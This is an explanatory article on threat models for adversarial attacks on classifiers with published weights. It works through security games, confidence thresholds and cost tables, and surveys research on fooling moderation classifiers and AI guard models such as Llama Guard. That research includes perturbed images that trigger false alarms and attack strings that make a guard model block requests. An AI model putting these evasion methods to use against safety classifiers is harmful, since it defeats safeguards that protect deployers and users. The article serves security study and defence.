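# Threat models for attacks that use a classifier's published weights to force confident errors

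## Released classifiers, adversarial inputs and security games

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" and "not spam" or the names of a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers for images and text are now neural networks, whose output depends on their weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and answer requests from there. Others release the classifier, which means that anyone can download its trained weights. A small charity can then run the model on its own machines, and outside researchers can check it. An attacker can also download it, study it offline without a time limit, and look for inputs that it labels wrongly with high confidence.

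The harm an attack can cause depends on the attacker's goals, their knowledge and the inputs they can submit. A threat model specifies all three. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks on machine learning, measures a system's security against a threat model, because a system can only be secure against stated goals and capabilities. A security game writes the threat model as a procedure, with players, an order of moves and a test of who has won.

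### From input to confidence

To a classifier, an image is a list of pixel values, x. The network passes the list through its layers and ends with one number per label. These numbers, the logits, can be positive or negative and of any size, and the label with the largest logit is the classifier's answer. A last step, the softmax function, converts the logits into positive scores that sum to 1. For K labels with logits z₁ to z_K, the score of label k is

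p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

and the confidence is the largest of these scores, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues define it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). With two labels, only the gap between the logits matters. A gap of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90 and a gap of 4.6 gives 0.99.

Because its scores must sum to 1, a classifier of this kind cannot indicate that an input fits none of its labels. Given a picture of random static, it still divides the full score among its labels, and it may give one label nearly all of it.

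The scores also look like probabilities of being right, but they may not be. Guo and colleagues call a classifier calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct. They compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the deeper network was more accurate but had an average confidence substantially higher than its accuracy. Dividing all the logits by a single fitted constant, called temperature scaling, removed much of the mismatch on most of their datasets.

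Even perfect calibration would give little protection against an attacker. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy on average over ordinary inputs, but an attacker chooses which inputs to submit. A classifier that is right on 99% of the ordinary images it scores at 0.99 can still be wrong on every image an attacker selects.

### Thresholds, human review and a running example

A deployer is whoever runs the classifier and acts on its labels. Deployers rarely want to act on every label, so they set a threshold, τ, and act without review only when the confidence reaches it. Below the threshold, the system abstains and a person or some other process takes over. In Guo and colleagues' example of automated diagnosis, control should pass to a doctor when the network's confidence is low. Coverage is the share of ordinary inputs on which the system does not abstain.

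A hypothetical image-sharing site runs a released classifier with two labels, "permitted" and "prohibited", and a threshold of 0.9. Three uploads might go as follows.

| Logit for "permitted" | Logit for "prohibited" | Label and confidence | What the site does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.0 | permitted, 0.95 | publishes the image |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | permitted, 0.73 | sends it to a reviewer |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | prohibited, 0.95 | removes the image |

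If 9,200 of every 10,000 ordinary uploads score 0.9 or more, coverage is 92% and the reviewers see the other 800.

Suppose the image in the last row breaks the site's rules, and its owner wants it published. A small change to the logits would only move it into the reviewers' queue, where a person would probably remove it. To get it published automatically, the owner must turn a gap of 3 in favour of "prohibited" into a gap of at least 2.2 in favour of "permitted", a swing of 5.2. The result would be a confident error (a wrong label with a probability at or above the threshold), and no person would look at the image. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would increase the required swing to 7.6 and send more ordinary uploads to the reviewers. It would not rule out the attack, because logits have no upper limit.

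Real systems work in much this way. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes an image moderation model from Google that answers "Yes" or "No" to the question whether an image breaks a written policy. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page offers the model with open weights. Its score is a variant of the softmax,

[exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α] / [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α]

where LL is the log-likelihood that the model gives to each word. With T = 1 and α = 0 this is the ordinary two-label softmax, while larger values of either constant pull the score towards one half. Google leaves the threshold to whoever runs the model. A newer example is Shieldstral, a classifier for text and images with three billion parameters, which Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, also built around a yes-or-no question. Its developer, the French company Mistral, offers no hosted version, according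 to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, so every deployer runs a copy of weights that an attacker can also download. Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, describes both uses of its output: continuous scores can feed a queue for human review, and yes-or-no decisions can drive automatic enforcement.

Attackers do probe systems built like this. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passed uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The count excludes the most damaging cases, the pages that the detector misjudged with confidence, because it would not have marked them uncertain.

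### White-box and black-box access

A classifier has open weights when its developer lets anyone download the trained weights, usually with code that specifies the architecture, the arrangement of layers that uses the weights. Anyone with both has white-box access and can run the classifier on any input, read every intermediate value and compute gradients. The gradients show how much slightly brightening each pixel would raise or lower a chosen score, so an attacker can tell which way to change every pixel at once without guessing.

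An attacker with black-box access can submit inputs to a model and see its outputs, but can't see its internals. *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), models this access as an oracle that takes an input x and returns the model's answer. Whoever runs the oracle can return every score or only the top label, and can stop answering after a set number of queries. These limits don't apply to an attacker who has a copy of the weights.

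Definitions of "white-box" vary. NIST's white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the model and its parameters, and an attacker who lacks only the data falls into an intermediate "gray-box" class. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) also gives the white-box attacker the random numbers used in training. By either standard, a developer who publishes weights but withholds the training set has not granted full white-box access. For released classifiers, the looser definition of architecture plus weights is more useful, because an attacker needs only those two to compute gradients.

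### Adversarial inputs and the norm ball

An adversarial input is any input that an attacker has designed to make a classifier err. It need not resemble anything else. A corrupted input is an adversarial input that the attacker makes by altering an existing source input.

Work on evading spam filters goes back at least to 2004, but the modern literature on adversarial inputs starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a different label, and they coined the term "adversarial examples". Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used no source image. They ran an evolutionary search, which mutates pictures and keeps the highest-scoring ones, and produced patterns that no person would recognise but that a digit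 classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. They also fooled a downloadable, already-trained classifier of everyday objects, though with pure static they reached 99% confidence for only 45 of its 1,000 classes. Many papers on defences followed, mostly about small changes to correctly labelled images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that few of those papers matched any real security problem. They described a threat model as the rules of a game, which specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions, and who moves first. Theorists still study small perturbations, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

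The standard way to make "small" exact is the norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of a source input x:

B(x, ε) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any pixel value. Under the ℓ₂ norm, it is the straight-line distance over all the values. In their experiments on photographs, Tramèr and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 16/256, so every value could move up or down by up to 16 of 256 brightness levels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attacker may change all of them.

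The norm ball is convenient because a program can check whether x′ lies inside it by subtracting x from x′ and measuring the difference. It is also convenient because, if ε is small enough, x′ keeps the true label of x (the label x should receive under the rules), so nobody has to look at the altered image to know that the classifier was wrong.

Size alone is a poor guide to a change's danger, though. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and it misread 1.64% of test images. Tailored changes with an average size of 0.058, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, made it misread every image in the attacked set. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. A ball around an image can therefore consist almost entirely of correctly labelled images and still contain one that an attacker can use, and a developer who tests random points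 in the ball will probably miss it.

### The security game

Cryptographers define security through games between a challenger, who runs the procedure, and an adversary, who tries to win. Salem and colleagues apply this method to privacy in machine learning. In one of their games, the challenger draws a training set, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick a record from that set or from the wider population. The challenger trains a model on the set and gives the adversary both the model and the record. The adversary wins by correctly saying whether the record came from the training set.

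Guessing wins this game half the time, so a raw success rate overstates the adversary's ability. Cryptographers correct for this by calculating the adversary's advantage, (P − G)/(1 − G), where P is the adversary's probability of winning and G is the success rate of someone without access to the model. An adversary who wins 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2.

Attacks on a released classifier fit the same mould, with a submitted input in place of the guess.

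1. **Setup.** The developer trains a classifier f and publishes its architecture and weights. The rules fix the threshold τ and the set A of allowed inputs. If the attack must start from an existing input, the challenger draws a source x at random.
2. **Attack.** The attacker receives f, along with x if there is one, and returns an input x′.
3. **Judgement.** A judge checks that x′ belongs to A, settles its true label y and runs f on x′. The attacker wins if f gives a label other than y with confidence of at least τ. In every other case the attacker loses, even if f gives a wrong label at 0.89 when τ is 0.9.

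A contest that Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), with pictures of birds and bicycles, has this shape.

The order of moves favours the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker had to commit first, the attack method would define a fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender could collect samples and train on them. But a developer who publishes the weights of f commits first, and the attacker can then fit the method to those exact weights.

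The attacker's probability of winning is taken over all the randomness in the training run, the draw of x and the attack. The concept of advantage also applies, because some ordinary inputs cause confident errors without an attacker. If 2 in 100 ordinary prohibited images are classified as "permitted" with confidence of 0.9 or more, an attacker who succeeds with 40 in 100 has an advantage of (0.40 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.02), or about 0.39.

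A game that fixes a single published f, lets the attacker submit anything in A, and has no random source involves almost no randomness. If even one allowed input causes a confident error, then some attacker wins every time, because one possible attacker already has that input written down. Salem and colleagues warn of the same problem in privacy games, where a claim about all possible adversaries is void if it covers one with the right answer built in. Whether a winning input exists is a separate question from whether an attacker with a limited budget can find it, and anyone who writes a game has to choose which one to address.

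Most of the details for the image-sharing site are still unspecified. The threshold is 0.9 and the labels are "permitted" and "prohibited". The allowed set might be a norm ball around a photograph that the attacker did not choose, or every image that a panel of reviewers would agree to call prohibited. An attacker might win by getting a prohibited image shown to the public or by getting a harmless one taken down, and the developer who publishes the weights may not know which goal an attacker has.

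## The parties, what they protect, and which wrong labels do harm

An attack on the image-sharing site involves more people than an attacker and a defender. The company that published the classifier may never have heard of the site. The site's managers decide what happens to an image labelled "prohibited", and its reviewers judge the images the classifier leaves undecided. The person who uploads an adversarial image may be an innocent carrier, someone who found it online and thought it was an ordinary photograph.

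| Party | What the party controls |
|---|---|
| Developer | training data, architecture, weights, and the decision to publish |
| Deployer | the written policy, the threshold, the action that each label triggers, and whether to install updates |
| Attacker | the design of the adversarial input, and sometimes its delivery |
| Human reviewers | the outcome for each image that the classifier passes to them |
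| Carriers | where and when they submit the input, and any text they send with it |

Other people may also see an adversarial input, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that these viewers don't always side with the defender. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will put up with strange cropping if it keeps the stream online, which makes them the attacker's collaborators.

Expert reviewers can be targets as well as defenders. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) concerns systems that choose which of several experts should handle a case. One attacker alters inputs so that they go to a less accurate expert. Another steers cases to an associate who earns more with each one.

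### One developer, many deployers

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) models an attack as a game with a single defender, who chooses how to train the classifier and also bears the consequences of its errors. When a classifier is released, one organisation trains it and others bear those consequences. Falconsai's *nsfw image detection*, for example, is a downloadable classifier with the labels "normal" and "nsfw" (not safe for work), which its developer offers for filtering explicit images in "various applications". Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads* reported 50.8 million downloads of it in 28 days. One company's servers may download the same file many times, so this figure isn't the number of deployers, but the developer still can't know what every user does with a label.

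Deployers of the same weights can face different attacks if they set different confidence thresholds. The hypothetical site acts only at a confidence of 0.9 or more. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how moderation models treat reclaimed slurs, describes a threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma, Google's text classifier. With two labels, the larger score is always at least 0.5, so a deployer with that threshold sends nothing to review. The prohibited image that needed a swing of 5.2 to pass the 0.9 threshold would need just over 3 at a site that uses 0.5.

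Deployers may also disagree about the true label. *ShieldGemma 2* relabelled some images from an existing dataset's "violence", "sexual" and "illegal activity" categories as not violating its own policies. The same output on the same image could be a confident error for one deployer and a correct decision for another, so the judge in the security game needs a particular deployer's rules.

After publication, the developer can do little to repair flaws. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company hosting its own model can correct a flaw for every user at once, while a fix to open weights helps only those who choose to install it. They wrote about general-purpose models, but the point applies equally to classifiers. In the game, the developer sets the classifier f during setup, and each deployer later chooses a threshold and a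 set of actions, so the developer has to plan for choices that deployers have not yet made.

### What an attacker can damage

Barreno and colleagues derive two security goals for classifiers that screen out harmful inputs. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets, meaning anything worth protecting from them. The availability goal is to keep attackers from interfering with normal operation. Integrity attacks usually rely on false negatives, where the classifier passes something harmful. In the paper's example, a virus author wants a virus to get past a filter. Availability attacks usually rely on false positives, where the classifier blocks something harmless. Here the example is an unscrupulous merchant who wants a security system to block a competitor's customers as intruders.

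At the image-sharing site, the integrity asset is a public collection of images that follow the rules, and the availability asset is ordinary users' ability to publish permitted pictures. An attack on either asset is targeted if the attacker has one particular image in mind, and indiscriminate if any image from a broad class will do.

Reviewers' time is also an asset, and an attacker can waste it without forcing any confident wrong labels. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI, describes attackers who flood a system with inputs that trigger detections, so that analysts waste time correcting those detections. The site's reviewers see 800 of every 10,000 ordinary uploads. An attacker who adds 400 images to those 10,000, each designed to score close to 0.5, increases total uploads by 4% but the reviewers' work by 50%.

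The last asset is trust. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* covers adversarial inputs that wear down trust in a system until its owner spends money on repairs or returns to doing the work by hand. Barreno and colleagues warn that users who notice failures may abandon a system, and that unnoticed failures can be worse. The damage to trust depends on how many errors there are and who sees them, so a run of visible mistakes can do much more harm than a single missed image.

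### A cost for each action

A label does harm only when someone or something acts on it. If the site's software only blurs "prohibited" pictures until a viewer clicks on them, a false alarm is a nuisance. Other deployers act more harshly. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that Meta's automated moderation was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users' appeals were often handled only by another AI system.

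Barreno and colleagues express harm as a cost function that gives a number to each combination of an input, its true label and the label the classifier assigns. For a deployer with a review queue, the assigned label and its confidence determine an action a, so the cost is C(x, y, a), where x is the input and y is its true label.

Barreno and colleagues leave out review. The spam filter in their experiments has a third label, "unsure", but they consider only two outcomes because most systems in practice only separate messages the user will see from those the user won't. At the image site, a reviewer's attention costs money, so review needs its own column. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) provide a formal basis for this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They study classifiers that can either predict or hand a case to an expert, and show that the problem reduces to cost-sensitive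 learning, where each choice has its own loss.

In the table below, each review costs 1 unit and reviewers are always right. M is the cost of missing a prohibited image, and B is the cost of blocking a permitted one.

| True label | Site publishes | Site sends to a reviewer | Site removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| permitted | 0 | 1 (needless review) | B |
| prohibited | M | 1 (useful review) | 0 |

The cells marked M and B are the two confident errors. An integrity attack aims for M and an availability attack aims for B. An attacker who wants to exhaust the reviewers aims for needless reviews instead. That attacker always loses under the rules of the security game, because in a needless review the classifier gives no wrong label at or above the threshold. A deployer who wants to protect reviewers' time has to add another winning condition for the attacker.

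The costs also determine the right thresholds. Suppose the classifier is calibrated and labels an image "permitted" with confidence p. Publishing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)M, and a review costs 1, so automatic publication is cheaper only when p is above 1 − 1/M. Likewise, automatic removal is cheaper only when the confidence in "prohibited" is above 1 − 1/B. A single threshold of 0.9 is right for both labels only if each error costs as much as ten reviews. If M is 50 and B is 5, the site should automatically publish above 0.98 and automatically remove above 0.8.

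The calculation covers only ordinary uploads. If an attacker alters a prohibited image so that the classifier gives "permitted" a score of 0.99, the site's loss is the full 50, not the expected 0.5.

M and B are averages, and single cases can be far from them, so the cost function takes the input x as well as the labels. Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that in the autumn of 2026 Meta's platforms restricted the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a candidate for the US Senate, and that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. Blocking a candidate's page shortly before an election does much more harm than blocking a holiday photograph, but error counts don't capture this difference. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta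 answered complaints from its own staff by saying that its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people while finding 10% more violations. Both figures could be accurate even if the remaining mistakes were the most harmful ones. The staff also said that moderation teams had shrunk to between half and two-thirds of their former size. Each needless review does more harm on a smaller team because it delays other cases for longer.

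The attacker also has a cost table. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues usually assume that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, though they say their arguments don't depend on this assumption. The assumption doesn't fit the image site well. Someone who gets one prohibited picture published may gain a few minutes of amusement while the site loses an advertiser, and gains nothing when the site wrongly blocks somebody else's holiday photograph.

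### A worked example: false alarms in guard models

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an availability attack with nearly all of these elements. The attack targets guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests to an AI service before they reach the main model. A user might send a photograph with the instruction "remove the background". The guard model classifies the two together as "safe" or "unsafe", and labels unsafe requests with a risk category such as violent crime. The service rejects any request labeled "unsafe".

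The attacker makes tiny changes to harmless pictures of landscapes, pets and everyday objects, then posts them on social media or in open image collections. Ordinary users download the pictures and submit them with their own requests, so they both deliver the attack and are harmed by it. The deployer is the company that runs the service. The service acts directly on the guard model's answer, without human review.

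The assets at risk are availability and trust. Shi and colleagues add that frustrated users may switch off the safety checks, in which case an attack on availability would also weaken integrity.

The attacker has white-box access to the guard model and works under two constraints. The change δ to the picture must stay within an ℓ∞ norm ball, with ε set at either 8 or 16 steps on a scale of 255. The attacker also has no control over the text that users will send with the picture. If G is the guard model, I the harmless picture and T the user's text, the attacker wins when

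G(I + δ, T) = (unsafe, c) for every T in the set of realistic requests

where c is any risk category. This condition has no confidence threshold, so an "unsafe" that barely beats "safe" counts as a full success. A deployer who sent doubtful cases to reviewers might see fewer blocked users and more needless reviews.

Shi and colleagues tested four guard models. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision has 11 billion parameters. LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard have similar designs but different base models, and ShieldVLM reasons about the picture and text together before it answers. The researchers sampled 100 images from each of two standard photograph collections and had another AI model write ten plausible user requests for each image. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a false alarm, as a range across the two collections.

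| Guard model | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4–80.5% | 82.8–84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard v1.2 | 74.0–77.5% | 78.7–79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard v1.2 | 78.4–80.6% | 83.2–85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4–72.8% | 75.6–77.2% |

The headline figure of 78 to 84% matches the results for Llama Guard. Across all four models the rates run from 70.4% to 85.9%.

Not knowing the user's text made the attack only a little harder. Success was 11 to 22 percentage points higher when the researchers reused the requests they had prepared the pictures with. The attacker can also choose which false label the classifier gives. In a separate test, 80.6% of attempts to make Llama Guard report violent crime in a harmless picture succeeded, as did 79.8% of attempts to make it report a sex-related crime. A service that bans users for some categories and only rejects requests for others would need to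 rate the harm of a false label separately for each category.

Two details make the main rates look somewhat stronger than they are. The formal condition requires an image to cause a false alarm for every realistic request, but with 100 images, a rate such as 78.4% is probably an average over image-request pairs, so some images may have failed to cause one for several of their ten requests. The guard models also had a false-alarm rate of at most 0.4% on the unaltered images, partly because the researchers had kept only images that Llama Guard called safe and had replaced any request that set off an alarm. The ordinary false-alarm rate would be higher in a live service, so the attacker's advantage would be smaller. Still, no plausible correction for these details would bring the main rates close to zero.

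### Would anyone do this?

Shi and colleagues suggest that the attacker might be "a competing service provider or malicious actor", but they give no example of a real attack. Gilmer and colleagues propose a useful test for such claims, which is to ask whether the attacker could reach the same goal more easily without causing a labelling error. If so, the threat model may be missing something important about the system's security.

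The competitor does poorly on this test. Suppose the rival service handles a million image requests a day and the attacker wants to block 1% of them. At a success rate of 80%, users would have to pick the attacker's pictures from among all the photographs online and submit them to that service 12,500 times a day. A company willing to break the law to harm a rival could more easily pay for a conventional denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with traffic.

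The attack is also specific to one guard model. Pictures designed for one of the four fooled the others only 0.7 to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues see this as an advantage for a competitor, whose own guard model would keep working. But the competitor would first have to learn which model the rival runs, and the rival could stop most of the pictures from working by switching to another model. Image processing before the pictures reach the victim is less of an obstacle. JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, reduced success against Llama Guard from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing the picture reduced it to 61.4%.

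An earlier version of the attack, on text, doesn't require waiting for someone to pick up a picture, but the attacker must tamper with a file on the victim's computer. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, found strings of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of users' requests. The attacker inserts the string into the template that the victim's software adds to every request, either by exploiting a software flaw or by tricking the victim into installing a bad template. An intruder who can do that could shut the program down instead. Zhang, Xiong and Mao answer that a stream of refusals is stealthier than a crash, which is a fair reply if the attacker wants the disruption to last.

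A targeted attack with pictures is more plausible than sabotage of a whole service. A political opponent could alter a campaign's best-known photograph so that a platform's classifier blocks it, then circulate the altered copy among the campaign's supporters. Supporters already want to share that picture, and a few hundred blocked posts in the right week might be enough to hurt the campaign. The attacker would still need to know which classifier the platform runs. The restrictions on political pages that Wallace reported show that such blocks attract a lot of attention even when an ordinary error causes them.

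### Profiling attackers before a release

Shi and colleagues specify their attacker's access and limits in detail but say little about skill, money or time. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should write such details down before they publish weights, because they can't withdraw the weights afterwards. Zhang's proposal, a master's project submitted at Tsinghua University in June 2026, describes an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Each has four or five tiers, with financial capacity running from under $1,000 to over $10 million and time horizon from less than a day to more than six months.

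Zhang bases the case for the scheme on a survey of twelve AI developers' safety policies. Many refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and several describe no attacker at all. Magic's policy, one of the more exact, describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who has three months and $1 million of computing. Without that kind of detail, two laboratories may believe they have tested the same risk when they have assumed different attackers. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, have published little such detail.

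Zhang had general-purpose models in mind, which might help an attacker build a weapon or break into a computer network. A released classifier is the attacker's target rather than a tool, and this changes the meaning of several attributes.

Money and time apply here almost unchanged, since they limit how much computing an attacker can rent and how long the offline search can last. Technical sophistication also applies, but the highest level of skill is different. Experts on Zhang's scale can alter a model's weights, which is how people strip the safeguards from a downloaded chatbot. Altering a private copy of a classifier doesn't change the deployer's copy, so the attacker needs only the more modest skill of running the model and computing its gradients.

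Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse open weights into four tiers, from ordinary users to well-resourced organisations, and stress that the upper tiers can do the hard work for the lower ones. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for anyone to download. An adversarial image is even easier to pass on because it is a single file. An attacker profile should therefore give the skill of whoever prepares the input separately from the skill of whoever submits it.

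The other three attributes need new definitions. Prior domain knowledge means biology for a biological weapon, but for an attack on the image site it means knowing which classifier the site runs, what its policy forbids, where the threshold lies and how the site resizes or compresses uploads. Infrastructure includes accounts on the site and ways to spread pictures, as well as computers. Organisational capacity matters mostly when the attack depends on volume, as in a flood of borderline images.

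Zhang's scheme has no attribute for what the attacker wants, because it covers only capacities that would help someone do harm. This omission matters more for a classifier, where two attackers with identical profiles can want opposite errors. If the developer adds 1 to the logit for "prohibited" on every input, an attacker needs a swing that is larger by 1 to get a prohibited image through, but smaller by 1 to get a permitted image blocked. A profile for a released classifier therefore needs a seventh entry for the cell of the cost table that the attacker is aiming for. A developer who doesn't know the cell can assign a probability to each.

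## What publishing the weights gives the attacker

An attacker who can't download a classifier has to study it by using it. At the image-sharing site, that means opening an account, uploading a picture and waiting to see whether the site publishes it, removes it or holds it for review. Each upload produces one of these three results and leaves a record, and the attacker may lose the account after a string of removed pictures. If the site runs a classifier with published weights, the attacker can do most of this work on their own computer.

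Access to gradients saves the attacker the most effort. Someone who sees only the model's scores could estimate a full gradient by slightly changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image in turn and querying the model each time. Including one query for the original image, this takes 150,529 queries. More efficient methods need fewer, but someone with the weights can compute the whole gradient with about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the model. One attack used in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) takes 100 steps and computes ten gradients at each. Estimating those gradients by changing one value at a time would take about 150 million queries for a single picture.

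The method works on current open models. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, 2025) ran a standard gradient attack on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, two downloadable models that answer questions about pictures. Both became less accurate, and the model that was more accurate on ordinary pictures lost more accuracy.

An attacker with the published weights can test images on a private copy of the classifier, with no fees, rate limits or logs. They can discard ten thousand failures and send only the image that worked to the defender's site. The defender therefore cannot use rate limits to slow the search or failed attempts to detect it.

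An attacker with a private copy can also test pictures before uploading them. Suppose an attacker without a copy prepares pictures that each have a 20% chance of getting through, and the site closes an account after one failure. With three accounts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. An attacker with an exact copy of everything the site runs can upload a picture that has already passed on the copy, and so needs only one account.

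The developer can't take back copies of the weights or monitor how people use them, as Zhang notes. Existing copies still run after the developer deletes the download page, and their owners can pass them on. An attacker can also keep every old version, which is useful when a deployer is slow to update or when pictures made for the old version still fool the new one.

### The developer moves first

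Suppose a developer can train either of two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, that are equally accurate on ordinary pictures. An attacker can prepare either picture a, which fools only f₁, or picture b, which fools only f₂. If the developer has to choose first and publishes the weights, the attacker can pick the picture that fools that classifier, whereas a developer who sees the attacker's picture first can pick the classifier it doesn't fool.

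| Order of moves | Attacker's success |
|---|---|
| The attacker commits to a picture, then the developer picks a classifier | 0% |
| The developer publishes a classifier, then the attacker picks a picture | 100% |
| A deployer picks a classifier by a secret coin flip | 50% |

The general rule is an inequality. Let L(f, x′) be 1 if the input x′ causes a confident error in f, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

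min_f max_x′ L(f, x′) ≥ max_x′ min_f L(f, x′)

The left side is the attacker's result when the developer commits first, and the right side is the result when the attacker commits first. Committing first never helps the developer, but it does no harm if some classifier resists every allowed input, because both sides are then 0. Theorems can guarantee such resistance for some models and small changes.

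The deployer, however, chooses a threshold and other settings after publication. If the attacker can't see those choices, the situation is closer to the table's last row than to the row above it. The deployer can also change these settings again after noticing an attack, unlike the developer, who can't change the weights once they are published.

### What a deployer can still hide

The threshold is the easiest thing to keep secret, but keeping it secret probably helps the defender least. An attacker with the weights can score harmless pictures at home, upload one that scores 0.75, and see whether it appears at once or waits for a reviewer. If each new picture scores in the middle of the remaining range, seven uploads are enough to place a threshold between 0.5 and 1 to within 0.004. The attacker can also skip the uploads and aim for a confidence of 0.999, which exceeds almost any practical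 threshold. That requires a logit gap of 6.9, so the prohibited picture that needed a swing of 5.2 to pass at 0.9 would need a swing of 9.9.

Preprocessing is harder to guess. A site may crop, shrink or compress each upload before classifying it, and any of these can stop the attacker's change from working. Attackers therefore design changes for a range of possible preprocessing. At each step of their attack, Mamede and colleagues randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled the picture and added noise to it, then chose a change that worked on average over the results. Compression alone may not protect a site much, since it lowered the success rate of the false-alarm attack on Llama Guard by only about seven percentage points.

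A deployer can also add fresh randomness every time the classifier runs. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) defines a security game for this case, called evasion under chosen-sample attacks (EV-CSA). The adversary receives a set of ordinary pictures, a limit ε on how much it can change a picture, a number of attempts N, and some or all of the classifier's code. A white-box adversary gets all the code, including the defence. A grey-box adversary may get the whole network but not the defence, like someone who has downloaded a classifier without knowing what the deployer has added to it.

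The adversary in EV-CSA can also ask the classifier to label any input. Sharad and colleagues note that a white-box adversary gains nothing from this, because it can run the code itself. The adversary gets only one attempt for each starting picture, and its score is n/N, the share of attempts that succeed. The limit matters because a randomised classifier can give different answers to the same input. If a picture fools it on 30% of runs, an attacker who can upload that picture five times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A site that relies on randomness would need a similar limit on repeats.

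Sharad and colleagues tested three randomised defences, including their own, which adds a small random amount to every pixel and then reduces fine detail. On photographs in 1,000 classes, their defended classifier was still right 53% of the time under a grey-box attack with one simple gradient method, and 70% of the time under a more elaborate one. White-box attackers beat all three defences by searching for changes that worked across many random draws, though they needed more steps or larger changes. Neither kind of attacker knew the random numbers in advance, so the classifier was protected in the grey-box tests by the attacker's ignorance of the method. A method used by many deployers is unlikely to stay secret for long.

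The deployer's remaining option is to add a check that the attacker can't download, such as a second classifier on the deployer's own servers. How much the check helps depends on which inputs reach it.

### A classifier inside a web browser

Google's Chrome browser warns users about phishing pages, which imitate real login pages to steal passwords. A classifier on the user's own computer does part of the check. Google had not published this classifier for others to use, but every copy of the browser contained it. Liang, Su and colleagues (2016) reverse-engineered it in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*.

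Google's phishing filter looked for features in a page's address, structure and wording. It combined them into 2,130 rules, each with a weight, and added up the results to get a total, s. The page's score was eˢ/(1 + eˢ), with a threshold of 0.5. Google had hidden the features by hashing them, storing a scrambled code in place of each one. But the same word always produces the same code, so Liang and colleagues could hash long lists of likely words and look for matches. In about a dozen hours they identified 815 of the 1,009 features, enough to read 84.8% of the rules in full. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, and all 100 got past the filter.

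Google also ran a check on its own servers, where nobody could download it. When a page scored 0.5 or more, the browser sent its address to the servers, which could examine it further. The servers could therefore correct false alarms, but they couldn't catch a page that the local classifier had wrongly scored below 0.5. The image-sharing site has the same weakness, because its reviewers see only pictures that score below 0.9. To catch confident errors, it would have to send reviewers a sample of the pictures that score 0.9 or more.

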